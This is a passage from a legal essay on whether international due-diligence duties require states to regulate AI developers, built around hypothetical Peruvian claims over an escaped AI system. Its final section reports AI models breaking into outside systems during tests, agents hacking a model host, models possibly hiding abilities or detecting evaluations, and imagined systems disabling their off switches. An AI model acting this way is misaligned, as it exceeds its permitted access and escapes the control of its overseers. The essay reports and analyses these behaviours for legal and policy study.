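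Some of the entries are debatable. Coco and de Souza Dias count Australia as a supporter because it said that a state's sovereignty over its territory brings "corresponding responsibilities", but EJIL: Talk! puts Australia with the states that use voluntary wording. It also describes Japan's position as somewhat ambiguous. Even clear supporters qualify their positions. The Netherlands regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right but acknowledges that other states disagree, and Denmark expects the rule to become firmer over time.

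Read literally, several of the supporters' statements would apply to AI firms. France's statement covers the conduct of private parties on a state's territory. Romania says that a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the necessary measures to prevent them. Finland's statement covers activities that cause serious harm to other states "whether using ICTs or otherwise" (ICTs are information and communication technologies), so Finland would find it hard to explain why AI is different.

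But most of these governments rely on the Corfu Channel judgment. EJIL: Talk! reports that only Costa Rica and Norway invoke the no-harm rule. The difference matters for AI because the Corfu Channel duty, unlike the no-harm rule, does not apply well to a company that loses control of a system it built lawfully.

### The Tallinn Manual's duty to stop an attack

The *Tallinn Manual* is a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, written by experts in a project initiated by NATO's center in Estonia. Its second edition, from 2017, states that due diligence already binds states in cyberspace. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

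The UN norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, but international law mostly binds states, so a criminal who hacks a foreign hospital usually doesn't commit one. The Manual therefore also covers conduct from any source that would have broken international law if the host state had done it. That test might even cover an AI system acting on its own. If the United States would break international law by shutting down Lima's hospital computers, an escaped American system that does the same would meet the test.

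The Manual is much less helpful to Peru on what a state must do. Its experts thought the duty required a state to end harmful operations, but not to take preventive steps. CCDCOE's online guide likewise treats due diligence as binding law but not as a duty of prevention. Suppose the United States let a company sell a model that writes excellent hacking tools, without any checks. If criminals used it against Peru and American police shut down their servers as soon as Peru complained, the United States would have met its duty under the Manual.

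### Two readings of the 1949 judgment

Coco and de Souza Dias argue that nobody needs to prove a special rule of "cyber due diligence", because general rules of international law apply to every kind of activity unless states have agreed on an exception. A law against theft likewise covers phones even if its drafters had never seen one. States have made no exception for computers, so the existing duties apply.

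They find four sets of such duties: the Corfu Channel duty, the no-harm rule, states' obligations to protect human rights, and their obligations to protect civilians in war. Due diligence, on this account, is the standard of care within each duty rather than a separate duty.

Their version of the Corfu Channel duty is broader than the Tallinn Manual's. It requires a state to prevent harmful acts as well as stop them, and it begins when the state should have known of them. They think the Manual borrowed its requirement of serious consequences from the no-harm rule. Even without that requirement, the duty excludes trivial attacks, because defacing an unimportant government website, for example, may not violate anybody's rights. They also hold that the duty covers harm without physical damage, such as disruption of financial services. Harm to Peru's banks could therefore fall under this duty,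 even though the 2001 articles require "physical consequences".

They concede that a state breaches the duty only when the harm occurs, which is a large limitation. A host state that supervised its AI firms carelessly would face no claim until an attack occurred. They wrote in 2021, and the ICJ's later climate opinion suggested that a state can breach the environmental duty before harm occurs.

The post on EJIL: Talk! rejects the premise that the duty is general. By its account of the Corfu Channel case, Britain had relied partly on a 1907 treaty about naval mines that applied only in wartime, so the Court needed another basis for Albania's duty to warn ships. The judges never elaborated on the famous sentence about a state's territory, which does not mention a duty to prevent, and the case was mainly about the right of ships to pass.

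The last point is fair, but the rest of this reading is too narrow. As the post concedes, nothing in the passage confines it to the sea. In Pulp Mills (2010), the ICJ traced the environmental duty of prevention to the care a state owes on its territory, quoting the Corfu Channel sentence. The Court evidently read the sentence as more than a rule about shipping.

The post also cites the 2007 genocide judgment, in which the ICJ declined to lay down a general law for all duties of prevention and said that their content varies. The judgment shows that a court cannot copy the details of one duty into another, but it does not rule out a duty of care in fields without their own rules. Coco and de Souza Dias also think that the care required differs between fields.

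A general duty of care is vague, so states would still have reason to negotiate duties for particular activities. Governments that owed each other reasonable care at sea, for example, would still want a treaty that defines it. This answers another argument against a general duty, that states would not have negotiated the specific ones if it already existed.

The post is more persuasive about the consequences of a general duty. It lists events and activities that can harm other states' rights but that states have not treated as breaches of a general duty of care, including banking collapses that spread abroad, foreign broadcasts, the spread of infectious disease and crises that send refugees across borders. It then asks whether the United States must prevent people from using ChatGPT or a voice-cloning tool for harassment, crime or political disinformation in other countries, and whether China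 has the same duty for TikTok.

A government that made its AI firms take sensible precautions would meet a duty of care even if some people still used chatbots for fraud. A rule that seems excessive for cloned voices may also be sensible for engineered viruses, which could cause a pandemic. But the severity of a harm affects how much care a state owes under an existing duty, and it can't create the duty. Governments did not treat the American banking collapse of 2008 as a breach of a duty of care, and the state hosting the AI firm would cite that if Peru sued it over a banking collapse caused by AI.

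### What governments do, as well as what they say

Custom depends on what states generally do and accept as law, so the number of supporting states matters. The supporters in the table total about 78 governments, counting every member of the African Union. Most of the United Nations' 193 members have taken no public position, and silence counts as acceptance only in special circumstances.

Besides the statements, there is some practice. In 2011 the Council of Europe, an organization of European states, recommended that its members take reasonable measures to prevent, manage and respond to significant cross-border disruptions of the internet. This non-binding recommendation is closer to the no-harm rule than to Corfu Channel. Governments do at least invoke the duty when they are the victims. In April 2020, for example, the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against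 hackers exploiting the pandemic, and 12 other states, including Turkey and Armenia, backed the call.

There is much weaker evidence that governments restrain their own residents because they feel legally bound. A country that arrests a hacker may just be enforcing its criminal law. EJIL: Talk! finds little state practice based on a sense of legal duty, and points out that many states carry out hacking operations abroad themselves.

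Supporters can reply that the sentence from 1949 was law before computer networks existed, so they don't need to prove a new custom. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, a book that treats harm prevention as a general customary rule, both reviews what states do online and reasons from existing principles. The choice of method largely decides whether the duty covers AI, because general rules are easy to extend to it, while a court that insisted on state practice would find hardly any.

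Coco and de Souza Dias seem right that using a computer does not excuse a state from the Corfu Channel duty. It would be strange if a government had to warn ships about mines but could knowingly shelter a gang that was hacking hospitals. The UN's voluntary norm doesn't refute this, because a voluntary commitment doesn't repeal an existing legal duty. But the critics seem right that nobody has yet shown a general duty to prevent such harm in advance. For AI, Peru therefore has decent support for claiming that a state must stop a known attack, but poor support for claiming that it must supervise the companies whose models make attacks possible.

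The United States might also argue that it objected to the duty. A state that openly and consistently objects to a custom while it is forming is not bound by it, and the American statement of 2021 would be evidence of such an objection. The defense would not work against a rule that was already custom, so Peru would rely on the 1949 judgment to show that the duty already existed, and the United States would argue that any wider duty is new.

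### The risk of retaliation

If a state breaks international law, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. Critics of a broad duty of care worry that it would let governments accuse each other of negligence and retaliate. Lemnitzer (2022), in *Back to the Roots*, sees a similar danger in the present confusion about states' duties, because a dispute could escalate if hackers route an attack through a third country and the victim disagrees with that country about what the third country must do.

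The danger of extending the duty to AI depends on when a breach occurs. If a breach requires harm, as Coco and de Souza Dias say of the Corfu Channel duty, a government cannot lawfully retaliate against a training run that has hurt nobody. If carelessness alone is a breach, as the ICJ's 2025 opinion suggests for the environment, China could accuse the United States of failing to supervise a training run and claim a right to disrupt it by hacking, and vice versa. That could give both governments a reason to regulate their firms properly, but it would also give each a legal pretext for sabotage. A government that wanted the duty to cover AI would do well to ask for an independent body to decide whether a breach had occurred.

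### The International Law Commission's new project

The Commission's work on due diligence could change the legal position, though probably not soon. Ridings's 2024 proposal for the topic, in *La diligence due en droit international*, traced the idea to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the treatment of foreigners, which did not concern the environment. That history helps Peru's argument, since it suggests that pollution is one application of an older and wider idea.

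The Commission adopted the topic on May 30, 2025. Ridings's first report, dated March 4, 2026, mostly surveys the history and the Commission's earlier work. According to UNIDIR, it acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes looking for elements that apply both across international law and in special fields, potentially including cyberspace. The Commission debated the report between June 30 and July 6, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026), and Ridings summed up the next day.

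The members discussed whether due diligence is a duty in itself or a standard of care attached to other duties. Peru could complain simply that the United States was careless only if due diligence is a duty in itself. A related question is whether due diligence belongs with the rules on how states must behave or the rules on what follows from a breach. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to settle this question, but noted that most governments in the climate proceedings had linked due diligence in some way with the rules on how states must behave.

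For Peru, it matters less than it may seem whether due diligence is a duty or a standard. Even if it is only a standard, it could attach to the duty in the no-harm rule, which would leave Peru in almost the same position. In a Cambridge lecture, Ridings raised the more important question of whether the ICJ has made it possible to recognize a general customary obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests. If there is such an obligation, the label hardly matters. If there is not, a court could use due diligence to measure care but would still have to decide whether the United States owed Peru any.

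Oyarzábal also warned against using environmental law as the model for other fields. He understood the appeal, since no other field has such detailed practice, but thought its rules would be distorted if they were carelessly applied elsewhere. He wanted the Commission to compare fields first and identify the elements they share. He mentioned that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had ended its own study of due diligence because it couldn't find a workable method for such a comparison.

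The warning could weaken the law on AI because Oyarzábal treats the impact assessment requirement as part of the environmental rule. If the Commission follows him, it might recognize a general duty of care that does not include the duty to assess, which is the part of the law that Peru could most easily enforce before a disaster. Peru could still argue that no careful government would license a dangerous system without studying it, but it would have to win that argument in each case.

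He raised two other points that bear on AI. He asked whether due diligence depends on territory at all, and thought territory an awkward basis for cyberspace. A broader basis would make it easier to hold the United States to account for a Californian company that trains its models in Norway. He also thought the Commission had not yet made clear how rules for private companies interact with the duties of states.

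Governments can comment on the International Law Commission's work in the General Assembly's legal committee, which began debating the Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports on October 26, 2026, according to the committee's page on the Commission. Their statements on due diligence are evidence of what they accept as law, so a host state that opposes a general duty has good reason to object early. As of late May, Ridings's project had no written comments from governments on file.

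The Commission is slow. If due diligence takes the 23 years that the articles on prevention took, the work will end in 2048.

### What Peru's banks could recover

Suppose the system that escaped from the Californian laboratory disrupts Peru's banks for ten days, at a cost of $100 million a day, before the company stops it. The American government had never regulated the company. The government learns of the attack at the end of the third day and could have the system shut down by the end of the fourth, but does nothing. Peru's possible claims depend on how far the duty reaches.

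- **A general duty to prevent significant harm.** The United States was already failing in its duty before the attack began. If Peru can show that proper supervision would have kept the system from escaping, it can claim the whole $1 billion.
- **Only a duty to act on known attacks.** The United States owed Peru nothing until the end of the third day. It should have stopped the attack a day later, so Peru can claim for the last six days, or $600 million.
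- **No binding duty outside the environment.** Peru can point to the voluntary norm and ask for help, but it can't claim compensation under the no-harm rule. It would need some other source, such as a treaty.

Government statements so far best support the middle result, under which Peru's claim depends heavily on the speed of the attack. If the system had destroyed the banks' records within an hour, the American government would have had no time to learn of the attack and stop it, and Peru would have had no claim. Only a duty to supervise the company beforehand would cover that case.

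Peru might avoid this problem in a claim over an engineered virus if a court accepted that the virus counted as environmental harm, because the duty to assess would then apply. The United States would answer that a disease spreading from person to person is a public health matter, and no court has decided whether such a disease is environmental harm.

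## The argument from precaution and the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

Peru would not have to show that a disease is environmental harm if it could rely on the right to life, which covers deadly threats of every kind. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use that right to argue that states already have a legal duty to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has five steps:

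1. The risk is uncertain but not negligible.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law and reaches beyond the environment. It means that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is serious or irreversible.
3. Precaution shapes the duty to protect life that human rights law places on every state.
4. That duty covers threats from private firms, threats that no human intends, and threats to people abroad.
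5. States must therefore pass laws on AI development, license it and supervise it.

No court has ruled on the argument, so it depends on how well older authorities support each step.

### An uncertain danger

Scientists agree that some risks exist, accept others as possible without knowing how likely they are, and disagree about whether still others exist at all. Druzin and his co-authors put extinction by AI in the last group. They fear that people could lose control of a system more intelligent than humans, which might copy itself or disable its own off switch, and that its goals might not match human goals. They think humanity could probably survive either failure alone, but might not be able to recover if both happened.

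Their main evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers questioned thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more, but the survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The 10% figure seems to come from another survey cited in the same footnote.

The mistake does little damage to the argument, which doesn't need a numerical estimate of the risk. In the 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the judges required precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. Warnings from leading researchers probably meet that test, as do statements from officials such as Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced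 AI could pose an existential risk. A host state can reply that the 2011 judges were interpreting a mining treaty, and that no such treaty covers AI.

### Whether precaution is a rule of law

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. Treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity contain similar language. Because treaties on chemicals and food safety do too, Druzin and his co-authors conclude that the principle now protects human health as well as the environment, and so can cover AI.

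The World Trade Organization's judges have been more cautious. In 1998 the European Union defended its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle by citing precaution. The appeal judges said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a panel in a dispute over genetically modified crops found that lawyers still disagreed about whether it was a general rule, and that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. The 2011 seabed judges saw only a "trend" toward making it customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite all these rulings, but they put the unfavorable ones in footnotes and give more weight to scholars who share their view.

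The United States brought both trade cases. In the first, it argued that precaution was an approach and not a rule of customary international law, and it could consistently argue the same about AI.

Even if precaution is a rule, lawyers disagree about what it requires. On the weakest reading, it only permits a government to act. James Crawford of the International Law Commission described it as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. This would help Peru defend its own laws. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held in a 2001 case about asbestos that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Peru might therefore be able to defend a ban on a risky American model against a trade complaint. But the ban would not protect Peru from a virus that someone made with the model in another country.

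A stronger reading of the precautionary principle, which the judge Antônio Cançado Trindade favored, obliges states to act despite scientific uncertainty. The wording of the Rio Declaration supports this only in part. It rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but not other reasons, such as a government's wish to beat a rival.

The strictest reading of the precautionary principle requires developers to prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues consider this logical for AI because firms hold most of the information about the danger. They would keep AI products off the market until firms fully understand the possible harms, which today would rule out every frontier model. They admit that this reading does not have enough international support. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ held that precaution did not reverse the burden of proof.

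Precaution has also produced modest results in court. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The judges did not stop the plant, but they said that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks.

The argument does not need an independent principle of precaution, because the ICJ already treats ignoring plausible signs of danger as a failure of due diligence. But due diligence applies only where a state has a duty to fulfil. For non-environmental harm, the right to life could supply that duty, so it matters more to the argument than precaution does.

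### Precaution and the duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. In General Comment 36 (2019), the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the covenant, said that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Relying on this interpretation would avoid the dispute over whether a state can breach its duty of prevention before any damage occurs. However, the committee's comments are not binding, and it endorsed precaution only when discussing the environment.

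The article cites Daniel Billy v. Australia to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, islanders complained about rising seas that could make their homes uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The committee considered that danger but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A host state could likewise argue that it still has time to prevent harm from AI.

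The European cases cited in the article also give less support than it suggests. Öneryıldız v. Turkey concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, and Budayeva v. Russia a mudslide. Both had killed people after experts warned the authorities of the danger, yet Druzin et al. describe the Court's cases on dangerous activities as covering threats that had not yet materialized. In Tătar v. Romania, over pollution from a gold mine, the Court did rely on the precautionary principle, but it found a violation of the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

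Cannavacciuolo v. Italy (2025), a more recent judgment, supports the argument better. For decades, criminals and businesses illegally dumped, buried and burned toxic waste around Naples and Caserta, in an area with 2.9 million residents. The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had to protect the residents' lives even though nobody could be certain how the pollution had affected each of them. The Court reasoned that a government could otherwise use its own failure to investigate as proof that it had no duty to act. The same reasoning would count against a host state that avoids testing its firms' AI models.

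Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life, and that the polluters were all private parties. But she adds that the Court stepped in only after decades of government inaction.

The Court still required a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in both place and time. In Italy the danger was well known. A parliamentary commission had reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and the uncertainty was about whether the waste had made particular people ill. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a danger of extinction at all. A model that tests have already shown can help an amateur make a virus would be closer to the Italian case than a forecast about future superintelligence.

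The Court has not applied this reasoning consistently. In *L.F. v. Italy* (May 2025), it again used precaution in a pollution case, but only under the right to private life. *Is Article 8 Enough?* (Radina, 2025) criticizes the Court for refusing to consider the right to life.

### Private firms, machines and people abroad

The legal authority for a state duty to regulate private firms is strong. The Human Rights Committee expects states to take protective measures that include "continuous supervision", and under Cannavacciuolo the duty covers private conduct that the state has made illegal. The firms themselves have no binding duty under human rights law, although under voluntary UN principles they are expected to respect human rights.

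The authorities also strongly support applying the duty to threats without a human culprit. In Budayeva, the court applied it to a natural disaster, and the committee includes diseases among the threats that states must address. The duty would therefore cover an AI system acting against its developers' wishes.

The argument gives much weaker support for a duty to people abroad. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage that activities in their territory cause to people outside it. Druzin and his co-authors say this "clearly" applies to AI, but the opinion was about the environment. They also cite the European Court's judgment in Osman, which concerned a killing in London and had no cross-border element.

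Their discussion of harm abroad omits a decision that goes against their argument. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal sued their own government and 32 others over climate change, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the claims against the foreign governments. A state normally owes human rights duties to people abroad only if it controls the place where they are or the people themselves. The applicants argued that control over their interests should be enough, but the Court disagreed. It also held that a state does not acquire duties to people abroad just because its decisions at home affect them.

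The Court accepted that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind", but held that the seriousness of a threat does not extend a state's jurisdiction. Peru therefore could not overcome this limit by stressing the severity of an AI catastrophe. The Court also found that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles did not help the applicants, because the articles mainly govern relations between states and do not bring foreign victims under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm began.

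One reply is that the Court limited its decision to climate change and left open cases of more localized cross-border harm. Another is that the Court stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming and transport, not from specific dangerous installations. Frontier AI comes from a few firms, so a host state can identify and control the source far more easily. But the victims could be anywhere, and the Court also worried about states owing duties to "people practically anywhere in the world", so comparing AI to a dangerous installation answers only part of its concern.

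The decision also conflicts with the views of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) describes this mismatch and a gap in protection. The decision does not bind the United States or China. The United States is a party to the covenant, and the Human Rights Committee reads it as protecting people abroad whose lives a state's activities directly and foreseeably affect. But the covenant refers to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this as excluding people abroad.

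Borders matter less when the risk is human extinction. If the United States must protect a family in San Francisco, who are clearly under its jurisdiction, from extinction, its measures will also protect a family in Peru, because no country can prevent human extinction only within its own borders. This argument does not work for smaller disasters. The United States could protect its own power grid from AI-assisted attacks without protecting Lima's.

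### The cost of waiting

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would be paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every course of action carries some risk. Delaying AI, for example, could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while experts do not agree that it could cause extinction.

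The objection is harder to avoid under human rights law, because the duty to protect life also covers disease. UNESCO has urged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A host state could say that it is fulfilling its duty by letting its firms develop AI quickly.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, he accepts a large margin of safety where nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophic risk, but he still wants governments to choose the cheapest way of getting that margin. The Rio Declaration likewise calls for cost-effective measures. A cost-effectiveness test favors inspections over a two-year ban if both would reduce a danger equally and inspections cost less, but it does not determine whether reducing the danger is worth the cost.

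This is a better reply to McGinnis than to Sunstein's original point. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines, and that a one-year pause would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save an expected eight million lives, but a million people would die without the medicines. If it cut the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save an expected 800,000 lives, fewer than the million lost. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Precaution stops a government from treating an unknown risk as zero, but it doesn't settle how long a pause should last.

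There are still two reasons to lean toward caution. A government can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can undo extinction. Many precautions, such as testing models and guarding them against theft, also take much less than a year. Sunstein's objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban than against a duty to license and inspect.

### What the state would have to do

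If the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate AI but leaves most of that duty's content unspecified. The European Court has required rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues repeat this requirement, add that states must investigate and prosecute those responsible for deaths, and leave the form of AI regulation to other scholars. They criticize the EU's AI Act for not directly addressing extinction, but do not say what law would be enough.

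The argument does not establish where the duty lies between minimal regulation and a ban. This is a serious gap, because the European Court gives governments a wide choice of means and will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. A host state with a short law on safety reports could therefore claim that it had done its duty. At the other extreme, the article says that if developers cannot design AI to respect the right to life, states must consider whether AI programs are compatible with that right at all, which could justify a ban.

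In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court of Human Rights said that Italy first had to assess the problem comprehensively, then manage the risks, study the effects on health, fight illegal waste dumping and give residents timely information. It also ordered Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. A government that took the same steps for AI would start by examining its firms' models, then act on what it found and tell the public. These steps are close to what the International Law Commission's 2001 articles require before a dangerous project begins.

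In his September 2026 speech, Türk also demanded independent checks, called on countries that host AI to unite around agreed red lines, and said he would write to the companies. He presented these steps as urgent but did not say that existing law already required them.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people already have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI, under international law and the law of most states. It relies on the right to life and the Genocide Convention, and claims that a state may sometimes break international law by failing to protect people from killers who are not its agents. The Genocide Convention adds little, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A careless firm has no such intent, and an AI system that killed everyone as a side effect of some other goal would probably not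 have it either.

### Peru's claim or the family's

A claim under the right to life would belong to the family in Peru, while a claim under the no-harm rule would belong to their government. This affects what each can complain about and where they can bring the claim.

| | No-harm rule and duty of prevention | Right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right? | Peru, which can also decide not to claim or to settle | Each person, whatever Peru's government wants |
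| Which harms count? | Significant harm, but states dispute how far the duty reaches beyond the environment | Threats to life from any source, but not purely financial losses |
| Does it protect people abroad? | Yes, that is its purpose | Disputed, and usually not before the European Court |
| Must harm have occurred? | Probably not for environmental harm, after the 2025 climate opinion | No, but the European Court requires a real and imminent risk |
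| Who can hear a claim? | The ICJ or arbitrators, if both governments have consented | Human rights courts and committees, if the host state has accepted their authority |

If an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals in Lima, the right to life would cover the patients, and there would be no need to debate whether software has physical consequences. The right would not cover the losses of Peru's banks, so Peru would need the no-harm rule for those.

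Druzin and colleagues see the many existing human rights bodies as a major advantage, since it can be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over other disputes about precaution. That advantage is small for the two main host states. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it ratified the covenant on the understanding that its own courts would not apply it directly. The committee can still question the American government about AI when it reviews the country's regular reports. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States under a 1948 declaration, but the United States does not regard the commission's recommendations as binding.

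China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and his co-authors would answer that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. The customary rule is well established for killings by a state's own agents, but it is much harder to show that states generally accept a customary duty to regulate a new technology because it might kill people.

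A binding judgment is more likely against a European state that hosts an AI developer, such as Britain or France. After Duarte Agostinho, though, the applicants would probably have to live in that state, so the family in Peru would have to rely on a resident to sue.

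## What host states know about their AI firms and do about them in 2026

A court would have to examine what the host state had done, whether the family in Peru sued under the right to life or Peru's government sued under the no-harm rule. It would ask what the host state knew of the danger, what binding rules it had made about catastrophic risk, who checked that firms obeyed and with what powers, and whether the host state told other states about risks and incidents. The answers below describe early December 2026. The verdicts are inferences that assume the duty of care covers AI, which no court has held.

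### What officials in Washington know

Some of the warnings are in the federal government's own files. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company then filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, so the United States could hardly claim that it had not been warned. But companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and under the Corfu Channel reasoning a general warning does not prove that a state knew of a particular danger.

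Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is more specific. It lists weaknesses in its own analysis, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might notice more often than it believes that they are being tested. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also disclosed that the filters that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

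METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but did not ask for any redactions.

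In a lawsuit, the American lawyers would cite this review's conclusion that the risk was low. Peru would argue that the review found the risk low only because the model was weak, so the finding would not carry over to more capable successors. Since the review was published in October, a competent official has had notice that each new generation needs a fresh assessment.

METR's next findings, on November 5, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most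 informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed. The public version put the speed-up in research at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. An official who read only the public version would therefore be slightly more reassured than the company was.

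METR is a private body, so what it saw does not count as the government's knowledge. That would protect the United States if a court asked only what officials actually knew, but much less if it asked what they should have known, because a government can demand the private version.

The clearest evidence concerns hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic did not find one of the break-ins, from January, until August because its first search had missed some of the records. In a worse case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Benton's *Why I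 left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

Congress knows about the Claude incidents because Anthropic reported them in a letter. Anthropic blamed the configuration error and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals", a claim it later walked back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). After that letter, the United States could not deny knowing that its firms' systems can break into strangers' computers without their developers intending it.

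Staff at AI firms have warned of much worse. Benton, who left Anthropic in August, wrote that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years. He added that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, was sincere in putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

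The ICJ's climate opinion requires a state to act on plausible signs of danger, and a 10% estimate from people who work on the systems is such a sign. A tribunal would not treat the estimate as a fact, since other experts give far lower numbers. The government has both the general warning and the specific one about hacking. On biological weapons, it has a published admission that one company's safeguards failed to cover some users for 11 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in October that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for such weapons. The government has mostly forecasts about loss of control of a far more capable system.

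### Voluntary promises in Washington

No federal law requires an American firm to assess catastrophic risk or get permission before it trains a model or uses it internally. The federal government has instead relied on promises from the firms.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the order concentrates on cybersecurity and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. In August, officials went over the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the threshold that decides which models the scheme covers is classified, so another state, such as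 Peru, could not find out whether a given model should have been tested.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page document, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Trump called it "morally binding". It promises four layers of controls and auditing, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. In October the administration's AI task force adopted a charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and on December 3 it and the companies agreed on dates:

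- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House says the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These controls are a sensible response to the hacking incidents, but they do little to stop a criminal who asks a model for help with a virus.

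The value of the audits will depend on how much the auditors see and whom they tell. Anthropic has gone furthest in public, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. But none of the dated commitments obliges an auditor to report to the government, whereas the Trail smelter had to send its records to both governments.

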